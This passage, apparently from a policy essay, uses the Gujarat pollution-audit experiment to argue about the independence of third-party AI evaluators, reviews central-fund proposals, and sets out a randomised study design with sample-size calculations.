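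Some firms audited plants under both systems, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. The change in reporting is therefore unlikely to be due simply to more honest firms joining the new system. The plants also responded, cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

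### How well Gujarat fits AI

This experiment, which has no equivalent in drug research, shows that auditors who depend on the companies they audit can produce very misleading reports, and that the same auditors can become much more accurate when the terms of their work change. AI developers also choose many of their evaluators, who may hope for more work or access.

But Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees, rechecks and bonuses as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. There is weaker evidence that the bonuses helped. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when they began, but the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses started. Duflo and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

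The size of the effect in the Gujarat audits is a poor guide to AI evaluations. Pollution has standard measurements and a legal limit, so it was easy to check whether an auditor was right, but there is much less agreement on how to measure whether a model is dangerous. The Gujarat auditors also competed on price and seem to have made up readings, while nothing in the published AI cases suggests that evaluators have done so. AI evaluators can be influenced in subtler ways, such as by the time they get or the wording they agree to, and rechecking their scores would not necessarily reveal this.

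The plants also faced a regulator that could close them or disconnect their electricity. Without such consequences, accurate reports may change little. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes another part of the same experiment, which roughly doubled government inspections from two to four a year. A preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers thought this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

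### Paying AI evaluators from a central fund

Several proposals would bring parts of the Gujarat system to AI. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that leading companies pay into a shared fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They give the example of each company contributing 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million for a top company, which is comparable to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

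Kalkar and colleagues want contributions to be compulsory, because a voluntary fund depends on the companies' goodwill. A committee would assign evaluators under published rules, and a company could object to its evaluator only for a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications. The fund would also set aside money to repeat evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat. These repeats would serve the same purpose as the rechecks in Gujarat.

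A central fund would not solve the problem of access. If a developer could still refuse to admit evaluators or limit what they saw, they would have a reason to please the developer, whoever paid them. The law required the Gujarat plants to submit an audit and, under the new system, to use the auditor assigned to them. A fund for AI would need a similar legal duty to be fully effective. It would also need some protection from its own administrators, who could favour evaluators that share their view of the risks.

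Making evaluations compulsory is not enough. The Illinois law, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" for an audit. This resembles the old Gujarat system, in which the law required an audit but the plant hired the auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives another example, a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

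Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way of paying evaluators, because there is so little evidence on which works best. This is reasonable for now, but an experiment could provide some.

### A study that could measure the effect

The most useful experiment would probably vary access and keep payment the same, since access is harder to replace than payment. A central fund would pay every team of evaluators the same fee. Under dependent terms, the developer would review a team's report before publication and then decide whether to give the team early access to its next model. Under independent terms, the team would be guaranteed access to the next model, and someone outside the company would decide what to redact for security.

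The study could work as follows:

1. A developer supplies two models and agrees not to change them during the study.
2. Each team evaluates one model under dependent terms and the other under independent terms. The researchers decide at random which model gets which terms and which comes first.
3. Before testing starts, the researchers register the tests, the scoring rules, the time allowed and the result that the developer would prefer.
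4. Each team rates the risk of each model from 0 to 100 and writes a conclusion. People who don't know the terms code the conclusions.
5. The researchers publish every rating and conclusion, whatever the result.

About half of the teams would test each model under one set of terms and the rest under the other, so differences between the models would not distort the comparison. A second experiment could keep access the same and vary who pays.

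A difference in ratings would show that the terms mattered, but not which ratings were more accurate. To find out, the researchers could plant known flaws, such as a switched-off check in a monitoring system, and count how many the teams reported under each set of terms. These flaws would serve the same purpose as the rechecks in Gujarat.

The number of teams needed is roughly (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d², where d is the average difference the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting and s is the standard deviation of the differences between each team's two ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and a team's two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, then s is also 20. Detecting a 10-point difference would then take 7.84 × 400 / 100, or about 32 teams. The table compares this with a simpler design in which each team works under only one set of terms.

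| Difference to detect | Teams needed if each works under both terms | Teams needed if each works under one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | About 32 | About 126 |
| 5 points | About 126 | About 500 |

Even 32 teams would be hard to find. At three people each, they would require 96 evaluators, and the field has only a few hundred specialists, so the researchers would probably have to recruit academics and security experts as well. A simpler version could give every team the same test results and ask only for a conclusion. This would measure bias in interpretation, where the drug evidence is strongest, but not bias in the testing.

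The design has other weaknesses. Teams that work under both sets of terms might guess the study's purpose and take extra care to be consistent, which would hide an effect. Developers also have to agree to take part, and those that do may be the least likely to punish an unfavourable report, so the result could understate the bias elsewhere. With 32 teams, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 7 points in each direction, so even an estimate of zero would be compatible with a bias of 5 points.
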